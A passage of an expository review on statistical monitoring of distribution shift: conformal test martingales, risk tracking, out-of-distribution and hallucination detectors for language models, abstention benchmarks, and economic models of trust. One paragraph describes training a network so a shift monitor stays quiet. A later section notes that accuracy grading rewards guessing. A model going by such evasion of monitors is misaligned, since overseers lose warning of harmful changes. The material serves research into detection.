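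Klivans and colleagues use the same idea for classifiers that divide high-dimensional inputs with a flat boundary through the origin. For other rules, they compare moments, which are averages of products of up to k input values. The squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so its average depends only on moments. If the moments of the old and new inputs match, an error bound for the old inputs carries over to the new ones, provided that polynomials approximate the correct rule closely from above and below. Comparing moments takes far fewer samples than checking that the two distributions are the same, which can take exponentially many samples in the number of dimensions.

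The certificate requires strong assumptions about the data. The training inputs must follow a known kind of distribution, such as a Gaussian, and the basic version assumes that one rule gives every correct label before and after the shift. If no rule does, the guarantee weakens to a multiple of λ, the smallest sum of training error and test error that any rule in the class can achieve. Klivans and colleagues prove that some dependence on λ is unavoidable. If concept shift reverses the correct label for a fifth of otherwise unchanged inputs, λ is at least 0.2, because any rule gets each of those inputs wrong either before or after the change. The learner can't calculate λ because it has no labels from the new distribution.

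For some kinds of rule, certification is also much harder than learning. Certifying a convex region takes time exponential in the number of dimensions d, while learning one takes time only about exponential in √d. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) extends the approach to some neural networks. For bounded training distributions, its algorithms take no longer than the best known methods for ordinary learning.

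### Why repeated testing raises false alarms

A deployed system receives inputs continually, so its operators will want to test more than once. If they run a test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate on a fresh batch every day, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79 per cent. Repeatedly testing a growing sample also raises the chance of a false alarm, but more slowly, because successive tests share most of their data.

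Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) demonstrated this in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* with a simulated coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time. They used a standard formula for a lower bound on the chance of heads, which should exceed the true value in at most 10 per cent of cases. The bound stayed within that error rate when they checked it once, at a sample size fixed in advance, but when they checked it repeatedly as the tosses came in, the share of runs with at least one error soon passed 10 per cent.

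Operators could divide the permitted error among the checks, giving half to the first, a quarter to the next and so on. This keeps the total below 10 per cent, but it leaves the twentieth check with a false-alarm rate of about one in ten million. More gradual divisions do better, but they still need more data than necessary because they ignore how strongly successive checks depend on each other.

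### Betting against the hypothesis of no change

A test martingale avoids the problem by treating monitoring as gambling. A bettor starts with one unit of money and repeatedly bets that the data have changed. The bets are fair if the data have not changed, so a large gain is evidence that they have. Conformal test martingales base these bets on ranks. In *Retrain or not retrain*, Vovk and colleagues (2021) proposed attaching them to any prediction algorithm to show when it needs retraining.

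Each new observation goes through the following steps.

**Strangeness score.** A fixed formula gives the observation a number v, which is higher for stranger observations. This number can be a single-input detection score or, if the correct answer is known, the size of the model's error.

**Rank.** The p-value is the share of all scores so far that are higher than the new one,

p = (number of higher scores + u × number of equal scores) / number of scores,

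where the count includes the new score and a reference set of normal ones, and u is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. A strange observation gets a low p-value. If nothing has changed, the new score is equally likely to take any rank, so p is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The p-values are also independent of each other.

**Bet.** Before the next p-value arrives, the bettor chooses a function that will multiply the wealth. It must average 1 over all p-values from 0 to 1, which makes the bet fair. An example is

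1 − (p − 0.5),

which pays when p-values are low.

The bettor's wealth is the product of all the factors so far. The test raises an alarm when this wealth reaches 1/α, where α is the permitted false-alarm rate, so the threshold is 20 for a rate of 5 per cent.

Suppose a shift makes every p-value 0.1. Each observation then multiplies the wealth by 1.4. After five observations the wealth is 5.4, after eight it is 14.8, and after nine it is 20.7, which sets off the alarm. A p-value of 0.9 would multiply the wealth by 0.6.

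Ville's inequality, proved in 1939, states that if nothing has changed, the probability that the wealth *ever* reaches 1/α is at most α. This holds because no stopping strategy can raise the expected wealth in a fair game above its starting value of 1. If the bettor had more than a one-in-20 chance of reaching 20, stopping there would give an expected wealth above 1. An operator who raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 20 can therefore check it after every observation for years, and the total chance of a false alarm will be at most 5 per cent.

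Nobody knows beforehand whether a shift will make p-values low or high. A network might become less confident on blurred images and more confident on overexposed ones. Real systems therefore divide the wealth among several bets or learn the direction from past p-values. Both methods keep the guarantee as long as each bet depends only on the past.

The guarantee requires the normal data to be exchangeable, which means that any order of the observations is equally probable. Successive video frames are not exchangeable, because each resembles the last, and hospital admissions that follow a daily cycle are not exchangeable either. A martingale may raise a false alarm on such data.

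The changes a martingale can detect also depend on the score. In *Deceptive Risk Minimization*, Majumdar (2025) trained a simulated robot on demonstrations in which the colours of the table and a bowl changed slightly from one third of the data to the next. The score was the distance between an input's features and those of its nearest neighbour in the sequence. With raw images, or with features from ordinary training, the martingale rose sharply after the colours changed. Majumdar then trained the network to keep the martingale low. Its features no longer revealed the change, and the robot performed better with new colours. But the same insensitivity would hide a change that mattered to the task.

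### When shifted data come to look normal

In a standard conformal martingale, each new observation joins the set against which later ones are ranked. After a shift, this set fills with shifted data, a problem called test-time contamination. Suppose there are 100 normal scores and every score after the shift is higher than all of them. The tenth shifted observation has an average p-value of about 0.05, because only other shifted observations can score higher. The average rises to 0.25 for the hundredth and 0.45 for the nine-hundredth, which is close to the average of 0.5 for normal data.

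A shift this large would trigger the alarm within about eight observations, before contamination mattered. A subtler shift may come to look normal before the bettor has won enough to trigger the alarm. Standard conformal martingales are therefore not guaranteed, in general, to ever detect a shift.

*Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales* (Shaer, Bar and colleagues, 2026) shows that the obvious remedy, ranking every new observation against the original reference scores only, produces too many false alarms on its own. If the reference scores happen to be slightly low, normal observations will keep ranking slightly high, and a bettor who learns this can grow rich even though the distribution has not shifted.

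Their solution is to charge for each bet. Apart from a scaling constant, the wealth is multiplied by

1 + η(p − 0.5) − |η|ε,

where η is the size and direction of the bet and ε allows for error in the reference set. A standard choice is ε = √(ln(2/δ) / 2n), where n is the number of reference scores and δ is the accepted chance that the error is larger than ε. With δ = 0.1, ε is 0.039 for 1,000 scores and 0.122 for 100. The bettor can profit in the long run only if the average p-value differs from 0.5 by more than this.

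Shaer and colleagues prove that the test will eventually detect any fixed shift large enough to overcome the charge. They tried it on ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet photographs, by monitoring the entropy of a classifier's probabilities. The test detected shifts faster than the standard martingale with 500 or more reference images, but not with 100. Its false-alarm guarantee does not hold for some unlucky reference sets. With α = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the overall false-alarm rate could therefore be as high as 14.5 per cent, although it was much lower in their simulations.

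Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, remove the need for a charge by calculating exactly how the ranks should behave. The n reference scores divide the possible values into n + 1 gaps. If nothing has changed, the probability that the next observation falls in gap j is

(1 + number of earlier observations in gap j) / (n + t),

where t is the position of the next observation in the stream. With three reference scores, each of the four gaps starts with a probability of 1/4. If the first observation lands in the top gap, the probability of that gap rises to 2/5 and the others fall to 1/5, because the top gap is probably wide. The bettor wins only by predicting the ranks better than this formula, so an unlucky reference set no longer offers easy profits. The overall false-alarm rate stays at or below α.

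The gain is greatest when normal data are scarce. Kuang and Xia monitored CIFAR-10 images corrupted at the highest severity. The table shows how many images each test needed to detect 80 per cent of the shifts.

| Reference images | Standard martingale | Fixed reference with charge | Predictive ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 176 | more than 5,000 | 28 |
| 30 | 61 | 3,757 | 23 |
| 50 | 40 | 94 | 20 |

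A bet on the average p-value cannot win if a shift makes scores more extreme in both directions, because the average remains 0.5. When the standard deviation of Gaussian scores rose from 1 to 1.5, the tests in the table almost never detected the change within 1,000 observations. A version that bets on the distance from the middle rank detected it almost every time. Dividing the initial wealth equally between the two kinds of bet covers both kinds of shift with little loss.

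Kuang and Xia prove that a small reference set limits how often a test can detect a shift if its false-alarm guarantee holds for all distributions. For example, if there are 20 reference scores from a Gaussian whose mean then moves by half a standard deviation, no such test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate can detect the shift more than 72 per cent of the time, even if it runs for ever. This is because the original distribution must still be estimated from 20 scores, even when an endless stream determines the new one exactly.

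### Shifts after a long quiet period

Most systems work normally for a long time before anything goes wrong, and bettors tend to lose money during that time. The bet 1 − (p − 0.5) is fair on average, but the average depends on rare lucky runs. Typical wealth shrinks by about 4.4 per cent per normal observation. After 100 of them it is around 0.01 of its starting value, so a shift that would have taken nine observations to detect at the start now takes 23.

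Shaer and colleagues reduce the loss by cancelling bets below a certain size, but someone has to choose that cutoff. Liu, Prinster and Orabona's *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (October 2026) presents a method that doesn't need one. It keeps the fixed reference set and the charge, and divides the initial wealth among an endless series of bettors, one starting at each observation. Each bettor holds its share in cash until it starts, so the one that starts just after the shift still has its full share.

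The shares must add up to 1, so later bettors get less. The bettor who starts at observation s receives

ln 2 × [1/ln(s + 1) − 1/ln(s + 2)],

which falls only slightly faster than 1/s. The next table compares this arrangement with a single bettor who makes the same bet throughout. As in the earlier example, every p-value after the shift is 0.1. The figures ignore the charge and the cost of learning which way to bet, and count only the wealth of the bettor who starts at the right moment.

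| Normal observations before the shift | Delay with one bettor | Delay with divided wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 12 |
| 100 | 23 | 33 |
| 4,000 | 547 | 48 |
| 40,000 | 5,386 | 56 |

The single bettor's delay grows in proportion to the length of the quiet period. With divided wealth, the delay grows with the logarithm of that length, so a quiet period ten times as long adds only eight observations. However, dividing the wealth makes the delay slightly longer if the shift comes early.

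In experiments, the competing methods adapted their bets, so they did better than the single bettor in the table, but their delays still grew with the length of the quiet period before the shift. On ImageNet-C, with 1,000 reference images and 8,000 clean images before the corruption began, the new method had a median delay of 51 images, compared with 245 for Shaer and colleagues' test. It detected 82 per cent of the shifts within 100 images, while the older tests detected none that quickly. In a simulation where the mean moved by one standard deviation, the older test's median delay rose from 24 observations when the shift was immediate to 216 when it followed 4,000 quiet observations.

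Liu and colleagues also prove that the detection delay must grow logarithmically for any test that limits the chance of *ever* raising a false alarm, even if both distributions are known in advance. Older change-detection methods can avoid this growth because they control only the average time between false alarms, but they are certain to raise one eventually. A factory that can tolerate one needless inspection a year may prefer them.

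The new method still bets on the average rank, so it also misses changes that are equal in both directions. Kuang and Xia's test detects those changes and needs fewer reference scores, but the bound they prove on its delay grows with the square root of the length of the quiet period. Combining exact ranks with staggered bettors looks like the natural next step.

### Separating harmful from harmless shifts

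All these martingales raise an alarm at any change in the score, including an improvement. Podkopaev and Ramdas argue that operators should instead monitor the model's risk, which is its average loss on whatever measure they care about, such as the share of wrong answers. Their test calculates an upper bound on the risk before deployment and a lower bound on the risk since. It raises an alarm when

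lower bound on current risk > upper bound on original risk + tolerance.

The lower bound remains valid no matter how often someone checks it, even if the data keeps drifting. The test needs correct answers for at least some of the inputs, but these can arrive late.

Podkopaev and Ramdas tried this on a digit classifier with a tolerance of 10 percentage points. Blurring the digits or drawing a zigzag across them did not consistently do enough harm to exceed that tolerance. Moving and slightly distorting them did, although a person would find those digits the easiest to read. So how strange a shift looks to people is a poor guide to how much it harms the classifier.

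In *WATCH*, Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) try to combine the speed of martingales with the ability to ignore harmless changes. They illustrate the problem with a model that predicts a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from age alone. In the first scenario, the hospital starts to admit more young adults. The training data included many of them, and their risk is low and easy to predict, so no alarm is needed. In the second, the patients are much older than those in the training data. In the third, a new microbe makes sepsis especially severe in children. The second and third should both raise an alarm, but only the third is concept shift.

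An ordinary martingale based on prediction errors would also raise an alarm in the first scenario. Suppose half the reference patients are young and half are old, and the model's errors are always smaller for the young. If all new patients are young, their errors fall in the lower half of the reference errors, so their p-values lie between 0.5 and 1. A bettor can win on this pattern even though the model's errors are smaller than before.

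WATCH prevents this by giving the reference patients different weights. It runs two martingales. One monitors only the inputs. When its wealth passes a set level, a classifier starts learning to tell old inputs from new ones, and its probabilities provide an estimate of

w(x) = frequency of x now / frequency of x before.

The other martingale monitors prediction errors. Once the weights are available, the system weights each reference error by w(x) when it calculates a p-value. In the example, the old patients get a weight near zero, so the system ranks the young patients' errors against those of other young patients, and the p-values spread evenly from 0 to 1 again.

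The two martingales together suggest a cause.

| Inputs changed | Errors still unusual after weighting | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Mild covariate shift, no alarm |
| Yes | Yes | Extreme covariate shift |
| No | Yes | Concept shift |

The middle row is less certain than it appears in the table. Weighting fails for patients far older than any in the reference set, because there are no similar patients to weight more heavily. But the same pattern would appear if concept shift arrived together with a change in the inputs, or if w were poorly estimated. An operator who sees this pattern should look at the data before deciding how to retrain the model.

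Prinster and colleagues tested the system on a survey of medical expenses, changing the inputs after 500 of 3,000 observations. The change made the predictions slightly more reliable, but the standard martingale still raised an alarm, while WATCH did not. On CIFAR-10, they brightened some of the images. The standard martingale quickly raised an alarm at the mildest level, with more than half of the images unchanged. WATCH raised one only at the strongest level, with only 30 per cent unchanged.

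They also measured the average delay between a harmful concept shift and the alarm, while limiting the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1 per cent.

| Data | WATCH | Standard martingale | Podkopaev–Ramdas risk test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical expenses | 116 | 115 | 537 |
| Bike sharing | 190 | 192 | 603 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 170 | 803 |

Adapting to mild shifts thus barely slowed detection. Martingales were faster than risk tracking partly because they only have to detect a change in the pattern of the model's errors, whereas the risk test has to establish that the model has become worse. The gap was also much smaller when both kinds of method controlled only the average time between false alarms, and it disappeared on the bike-sharing data.

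### What cannot be known without labels

WATCH needs the correct answer for each observation, because its main score is the size of the model's error. This requirement is hard to avoid. Two hospitals could receive identical streams of patients, but at one the link between symptoms and sepsis is the same as in the training data, while at the other a new microbe has changed it. Any test that uses only the inputs and the model's outputs will behave the same way at both, whatever its score or betting strategy, since the outputs depend only on the inputs. If it rarely raises a false alarm at the first hospital, it will rarely detect the problem at the second.

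The same argument applies to covariate shift. A test on unlabelled data can establish that patients are now older, but not whether the model is right about them. Klivans and colleagues can certify their learner's accuracy only because they assume that a single rule from a known class gives nearly all the correct labels both before and after the shift. Nobody can verify that assumption from the inputs for a neural network in a hospital.

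A modest number of labels can reveal a large loss of accuracy. Suppose a model was originally right 95 per cent of the time, and doctors check 100 randomly chosen cases. If they treat ten or more errors as a sign of trouble, the chance of a false alarm is about 3 per cent. If accuracy has fallen to 85 per cent, they have about a 94 per cent chance of noticing. Repeating the check every month would require one of the sequential methods above.

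Doctors have to choose the cases they check at random. If they follow up only the patients whom the model flags, they will discover its false alarms but not the cases it misses. An unlabelled test on the inputs is still useful, because it runs on every patient with almost no effort and can show when the doctors should check more cases. But the model may be failing even when the test raises no alarm, so the doctors have to keep checking some cases.

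## Applying the checks to large language models

Unlike a sepsis model, which takes a fixed set of inputs and predicts one thing, a large language model takes any text and produces more text. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word, picks one, and repeats. Developers usually train it on a large part of the web.

It is hard to say what lies outside a large language model's training distribution. Almost any ordinary prompt resembles something on the web, and outsiders can seldom check because developers often keep the training data secret. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024) argue in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* that the term "in-distribution" needs rethinking now that developers adapt one general model to many uses. In practice, researchers choose a narrower reference, such as the documents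 a company used to fine-tune the model (train it further) or a collection of acceptable prompts.

A familiar prompt doesn't guarantee a right answer either. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 current models simple questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The top five models were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time, but on average they got all four questions in a related group right only 85.8 per cent of the time. If errors were random, a model that is right 97 per cent of the time would get all four right 89 per cent of the time. Occasional slips would therefore explain most of the drop, and a detector of unfamiliar prompts would catch few of them.

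A language model can give a bad answer for several reasons. The prompt may be unfamiliar, such as a request in an invented code. The prompt may be ordinary but ask for a fact the model lacks, such as a village doctor's birthday. Or the model may have the knowledge it needs and still answer unreliably, for instance by dropping a digit in a long multiplication. Researchers often call any confident false statement a hallucination, whatever its cause. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, a survey by Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), treats distribution shift, uncertainty and hallucination as separate topics, but many detectors do not separate them.

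### Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base

Zhang and colleagues use the original model, called the base, as a stand-in for all text outside the fine-tuning data. Their score is

S(x) = p_base(x) / p_fine-tuned(x),

and a high value raises the alarm. Each p(x) is the product of the probabilities that the model gives to the tokens of x. The base has the same role as the background model that Ren and colleagues trained on corrupted data, but many companies already have both models and need no further training.

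Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on contracts, and it then receives two texts.

| Text | Log-probability, base | Log-probability, fine-tuned | Log of S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract, 100 tokens | −300 | −200 | −100 |
| Film review, 10 tokens | −35 | −40 | 5 |

Used alone, the fine-tuned model gives the review the higher probability, because the probability of a short text is a product of fewer numbers below one. The ratio compares two models on the same text, which removes most of the effect of length. In a test with newsgroup posts as normal data and much shorter sentences from film reviews as OOD data, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model had an AUROC of 0.008 with the probability alone and 1.000 with the ratio.

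OOD inputs that resembled the known data were harder to detect. On CLINC150, a set of requests to a virtual assistant, the ratio had an AUROC of 0.917 and accepted 38 per cent of OOD requests at the usual threshold. A method that also used the labels of the 150 known kinds of request accepted 9 per cent.

The ratio's accuracy depends on how well the base model fits the OOD text. When the other model was fine-tuned only on legitimate messages, the ratio detected spam in the Enron emails with an AUROC of 0.991, compared with 0.721 for the probability alone. On text messages, the ratio did worse, with an AUROC of 0.866 compared with 0.960 for the probability alone. Spammers misspell words on purpose to get past filters, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that this makes a model of ordinary language a poor substitute for a model of spam.

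Short questions also contain too little evidence. For MetaMath, a Llama 2 model fine-tuned on mathematics, the ratio computed on the question had an AUROC of only 0.13 when the OOD data were general yes-or-no questions. Zhang and colleagues therefore had the fine-tuned model answer first. When asked whether the US has nuclear power plants, MetaMath calculated the percentage of states that have one and answered 30. Computing the ratio on the answer alone raised the AUROC to 0.61, and computing it on the answer given the question raised it to 0.75. But for a model fine-tuned on law, the AUROC was 0.89 for the answer alone and 0.13 for the answer given the question. The ratio for the answer alone was the only version that beat chance in every test, though it was not always the best.

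This method detects text unlike the fine-tuning data. The base model may still answer a flagged question easily, so Zhang and colleagues suggest using the ratio to decide whether the base model or the fine-tuned model should reply.

### Distances between token features

A language model computes a list of features for every token, so a distance score for a whole text has to combine these lists. The simplest method is to average them and take the Mahalanobis distance of the average. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can fail. Suppose that each normal text has one token near the point (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while each OOD text has tokens near (−1, 1) and (1, −1). All the averages lie near (0, 0), so the distance cannot separate the two groups.

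AP-OOD uses a weighted average that favours tokens pointing in a chosen direction w. The weight of a token with features z is proportional to e^(β w·z), where β controls how strong the preference is. With w = (1, 1) and β = 1, the normal tokens have values of 2 and −2 along w. Their weights are 0.98 and 0.02, and the weighted average is 1.93. Both OOD tokens have a value of 0, so their average is 0 and the groups separate. The full score adds up squared differences over many directions,

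d² = Σ_j (w_j · z̄_j − w_j · μ_j)²,

where z̄_j is the weighted average for the text and μ_j the same average over all the training texts. The method learns the directions from normal texts alone, though it can also use examples of OOD text. With β = 0 and as many directions as features, it reduces to the Mahalanobis distance.

Hofmann and colleagues tested out-of-distribution detection on a model that summarises BBC news articles. Such models are known to summarise a CNN article as "All images are copyrighted". The table gives the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate (FPR@95), in per cent, for detectors that use features of the input.

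| OOD texts | Mahalanobis distance | AP-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 92.2 | 12.9 |
| Newsroom articles | 64.0 | 5.8 |
| Reddit posts | 2.4 | 0.0 |
| Chat dialogues | 0.2 | 0.0 |

The gain was largest for news from other publishers, the OOD texts most like the training data. Perplexity, which measures how improbable the model finds each token of its own output on average, had an AUROC of 0.42 on the CNN and Daily Mail articles, worse than chance. AP-OOD performed much worse in English-to-French translation, where it still accepted 70 per cent of OOD texts, compared with 77 per cent for the best earlier method. Both tasks score a detector on whether it recognises texts from a different source than the training data. A summary of a CNN article may still be good, so these figures do not measure how many bad summaries the detector would stop.

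Researchers disagree about whether fine-tuning helps distance scores. *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2023) found that fine-tuning usually improved detection in LLaMA models, because normal inputs formed clusters by class and OOD inputs stayed outside them. Earlier work on smaller models had found that fine-tuning made distance scores worse.

### Screening prompts for typicality

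*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) cites that earlier work as a reason to avoid fine-tuning altogether. Its system, T3, screens prompts for harmful content by checking whether they resemble safe ones. T3 builds on typicality but uses distances between texts instead of densities.

T3 uses a collection of safe prompts and three ready-made models that turn a text into a list of numbers. Ganguly and colleagues collected about 40,000 prompts, but found that 500 were enough for good results on most tests. For each of the three models, T3 draws a ball around every safe prompt that reaches to its k-th nearest safe neighbour. It then computes four quantities for a new prompt:

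- whether the prompt falls inside any of the balls;
- how many of the balls contain it;
- what share of the safe prompts fall inside a ball around the new prompt;
- whether any safe prompt does.

The ball around the new prompt extends to its k-th nearest neighbour in the batch being tested, so the prompt's score can depend on the other prompts in that batch. The three models give twelve numbers in all. A standard density model or one-class classifier is fitted to the numbers for safe prompts and then turns the new prompt's numbers into a score.

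Ganguly and colleagues report FPR@95 as the share of safe prompts that the system flags when its threshold catches 95 per cent of harmful ones, which is the reverse of the field's usual practice. The table compares the better of T3's two versions with the best competing system on each test.

| Harmful texts | T3, per cent | Best competitor, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| OffensEval (offensive tweets) | 2.0 | 51.7 (Perspective API) |
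| Davidson (hateful and offensive tweets) | 3.5 | 10.7 (Perspective API) |
| Civil Comments (toxic comments) | 17.2 | 14.1 (Perspective API) |
| AdvBench (harmful requests) | 15.8 | 66.5 (PolyGuard) |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 58.5 | 36.0 (Llama Guard 3) |
| XSTest (unsafe requests) | 81.4 | 73.8 (Perspective API) |

The paper's headline comparison for OffensEval is with a system that flagged 75.2 per cent. Perspective API did better than that, but T3's lead on OffensEval is still very large. However, the safe texts in these tests are instructions to chatbots, while the harmful texts in the first two rows are tweets. A detector could score well by telling tweets from instructions, just as Lee and Kang's detectors learned to recognise an image collection. Harmless tweets would have made a fairer comparison. On OR-Bench, which is built around safe prompts that look risky, T3 flagged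 22 per cent and Llama Guard 3 flagged 15 per cent.

Ganguly and colleagues describe adversarial prompts as OOD by definition, because they must depart from natural language. This is plausible for a prompt full of strange symbols, but people can also ask for something harmful in plain English. The weak results on XSTest and HarmBench suggest that such requests often look typical. T3 measures a prompt's novelty without using the model that will answer it, so it cannot warn that the model is about to get an ordinary question wrong.

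### Treating a hallucination as an OOD input

Choosing the next token is a classification task with a very large number of classes. In *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026) therefore compare a hallucination to a classifier's answer for an input from an unknown class, and adapt two OOD scores to detect hallucinations. They count any incorrect response as a hallucination.

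Like Stoica and colleagues' distance for image classifiers, one of the scores measures how far the features z would have to move before a different token came out on top. For the top token a and an alternative b, the distance is at least

|(w_a − w_b) · z + (c_a − c_b)| / ‖w_a − w_b‖,

where w and c are the weights and constants that produce each token's logit. The numerator is the lead of a over b. If a leads by 3 and the two weight vectors are 2 apart, the distance is 1.5. The method divides this by how far z lies from the average training features, then averages over the most likely alternatives and over all the tokens in the answer. A low result raises the alarm.

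Only the developer can compute the average training features, and even for the developer this would take a great deal of computation. Liu and colleagues instead use the point where the logits are as equal as possible. For a model whose constants are all zero, that point is the origin.

The table gives AUROC for separating right from wrong answers to common-sense questions (CSQA) and school mathematics problems (GSM8K).

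| Method | Llama 3.2 3B, CSQA | Llama 3.2 3B, GSM8K | Qwen 2.5 7B, CSQA | Qwen 2.5 7B, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.632 | 0.696 | 0.619 | 0.715 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.477 | 0.510 | 0.680 | 0.703 |
| Checking three sampled answers for contradictions | 0.642 | 0.743 | 0.602 | 0.762 |
| Distance to other tokens | 0.692 | 0.764 | 0.725 | 0.772 |

The distance score performed best each time, and it added less than a millisecond to the 32 milliseconds that Llama took per token. Its advantage can shrink on TriviaQA, where right and wrong answers are often only a few tokens long. With an AUROC near 0.75, it also misses many errors or flags many correct answers.

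Liu and colleagues say that OOD detection and hallucination detection both come down to measuring the model's uncertainty. Li and colleagues' criticism of image classifiers applies here, because a small lead between two tokens shows doubt about which to choose, whether the cause is a missing fact or two good synonyms. The school problems are also a familiar kind of text. The method is therefore useful for detecting uncertain answers, but it is connected with novelty mainly because its formulas came from OOD detection.

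### Looking for missing knowledge in the gradients

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *GRADE*, try to detect whether a model has the knowledge to answer a question. They distinguish this from uncertainty, since a model can be highly confident and wrong. Their method uses gradients, which show how training would change a model's weights to reduce a given loss:

1. Give the model a question and compute a loss. Before the model answers, the loss is the entropy of its next-token probabilities. Afterwards, it is the negative log-probability of the model's own answer.
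2. In each layer, compute the gradient of this loss and estimate over how many directions it spreads.
3. Divide by the same estimate for the layer's hidden states, the internal values that the question produces.
4. Train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from these ratios whether the model will answer correctly.

The estimate in step 2 is called the stable rank. In the version used before answering, it is Σ λ_i / λ_1, where the λ_i measure the gradient's strength in each direction and λ_1 is the largest. Strengths of 10, 5 and 1 give 1.6, while three equal strengths give 3. Dividing it by the hidden states' rank reduces the influence of input length. In one test, the correlation with input length was 0.59 for the hidden states' rank and 0.18 for the ratio.

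The table shows how often each method correctly predicted whether Llama 3.1 8B could answer, in per cent.

| Method | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model | 52.3 | 53.6 | 50.1 |
| Entropy of the answer's tokens | 61.6 | 59.6 | 66.1 |
| Probe on hidden states | 77.1 | 73.7 | 75.3 |
| GRADE, before answering | 83.0 | 75.4 | 77.0 |
| GRADE, after answering | 79.4 | 77.8 | 89.1 |

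The version of GRADE that needs no answer did best on simple factual questions, and the version that needs one did best where the model had to reason in several steps. But on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the probe on hidden states was more accurate than GRADE, at 75.9 per cent compared with at most 72.7 per cent.

Both probes had an advantage over the first two methods because they trained on examples of right and wrong answers. They may partly have learned which kinds of question the model tends to get wrong. Wang and colleagues partly addressed this by training on HotpotQA questions without supporting documents and testing on questions with them. GRADE had an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.67 for the hidden-state probe.

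The large gap between GRADE and entropy suggests that the model's internal values contain evidence of errors that its output probabilities do not show. But the training labels record only whether an answer was right, so GRADE cannot distinguish a wrong answer to a MATH problem caused by a slip in algebra from one caused by a missing theorem. In Guérin and colleagues' terms, it detects out-of-model-scope inputs.

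### Asking the model, or letting it decline

Asking a model how confident it is requires no access to its internal values, so it is the easiest method to use with a commercial product. It did poorly in both comparisons above, with results close to chance for the Llama models. But those models are small and old by late 2026, and Qwen's stated judgement was about as good as perplexity on GSM8K and better on CSQA. These results are a reason to test a model's stated confidence before relying on it.

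Developers can also instruct a model to abstain when it lacks the evidence to answer. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) tried this on 50 questions with the older models GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Both stopped answering questions they should have declined, but they also declined 10 per cent of the questions they could have answered. These rates are rough because the test used so few questions.

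Models may guess because tests reward guessing. If a right answer earns one point and everything else earns none, even a guess with a 10 per cent chance of success is better than declining. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) cites an April 2026 article in *Nature* titled "Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations". If a wrong answer loses a point, the best policy is to answer only when the chance of being right exceeds 50 per cent, which is Chow's rule again. *I-CALM* (2026) puts such rewards and penalties in the prompt, so users can apply the method without retraining the model.

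Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) scores models in this way on difficult factual questions. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining to answer. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not fully correct. In the version launched in October 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 was the most accurate, with 68 per cent of answers right.

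These figures imply that Fable 5.1 answered about 22 per cent of the questions wrongly, and so had a hallucination rate of roughly 70 per cent. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate was 11 per cent, which together with its net score implies that it answered about 59 per cent of the questions correctly and only 5 per cent wrongly. Fable 5.1 is therefore the better choice if the user can check the answers; otherwise, Gemini 4 Carbon is better.

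Models have improved quickly on the benchmark. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched it in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero. The current version is harder because it leaves out questions that most models had learned to answer.

A low hallucination rate alone is weak evidence of knowledge, because a model can achieve one by declining to answer nearly every question. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate in October, at 4 per cent, but on an earlier version of the leaderboard Artificial Analysis ranked MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, first with 1 per cent. The rate also doesn't measure calibration, because it ignores how confident the model was.

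### Errors that are neither novel nor uncertain

If thousands of web pages repeat a misconception, a question about it resembles the model's training data, and the model's uncertainty may be low even when its answer is false. TruthfulQA is a benchmark of such questions. With Llama 3.2 3B, Liu and colleagues' two scores both had an AUROC of 0.68 on it, compared with 0.64 for perplexity, so uncertainty gives only a weak warning of these errors.

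A law firm could use the likelihood ratio to reject questions unrelated to law, and a probe like GRADE to flag answers that resemble the model's past mistakes. An answer that repeats a popular legal myth might pass both checks. The probe can learn to catch it only if someone has already marked similar answers as wrong. Otherwise, the firm has to compare the answer with the statute.

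## When agents in economic theory stop trusting a model

Economists study the same problem in people, firms and central banks that keep using a wrong model. Their theories specify what makes an agent stop trusting its current model (the trigger) and what the agent does next.

A strict Bayesian would need no trigger, because it would start with a prior over every possible model and average their forecasts. Cho and Kasa (2015), in *Learning and Model Validation*, argue that nobody can do this for something as complicated as an economy. They quote Leonard Savage, a founder of Bayesian decision theory, who wrote that it is "utterly beyond our power to plan a picnic" on that principle. A realistic agent works with only a few models, all of which may be wrong.

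### A coin that fits neither hypothesis

*Dynamic Concern for Misspecification* (Lanzani, 2025) gives a small example of such an agent. Before each toss of a coin, the agent can bet on heads, bet on tails or stay out. A correct bet pays 1, a wrong one costs 1, and staying out pays nothing. The agent initially assigns equal probability to two hypotheses, that the coin lands heads 90 per cent of the time and that it does so 40 per cent of the time. The true figure is 60 per cent.

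The relative entropies show which hypothesis the agent will come to believe:

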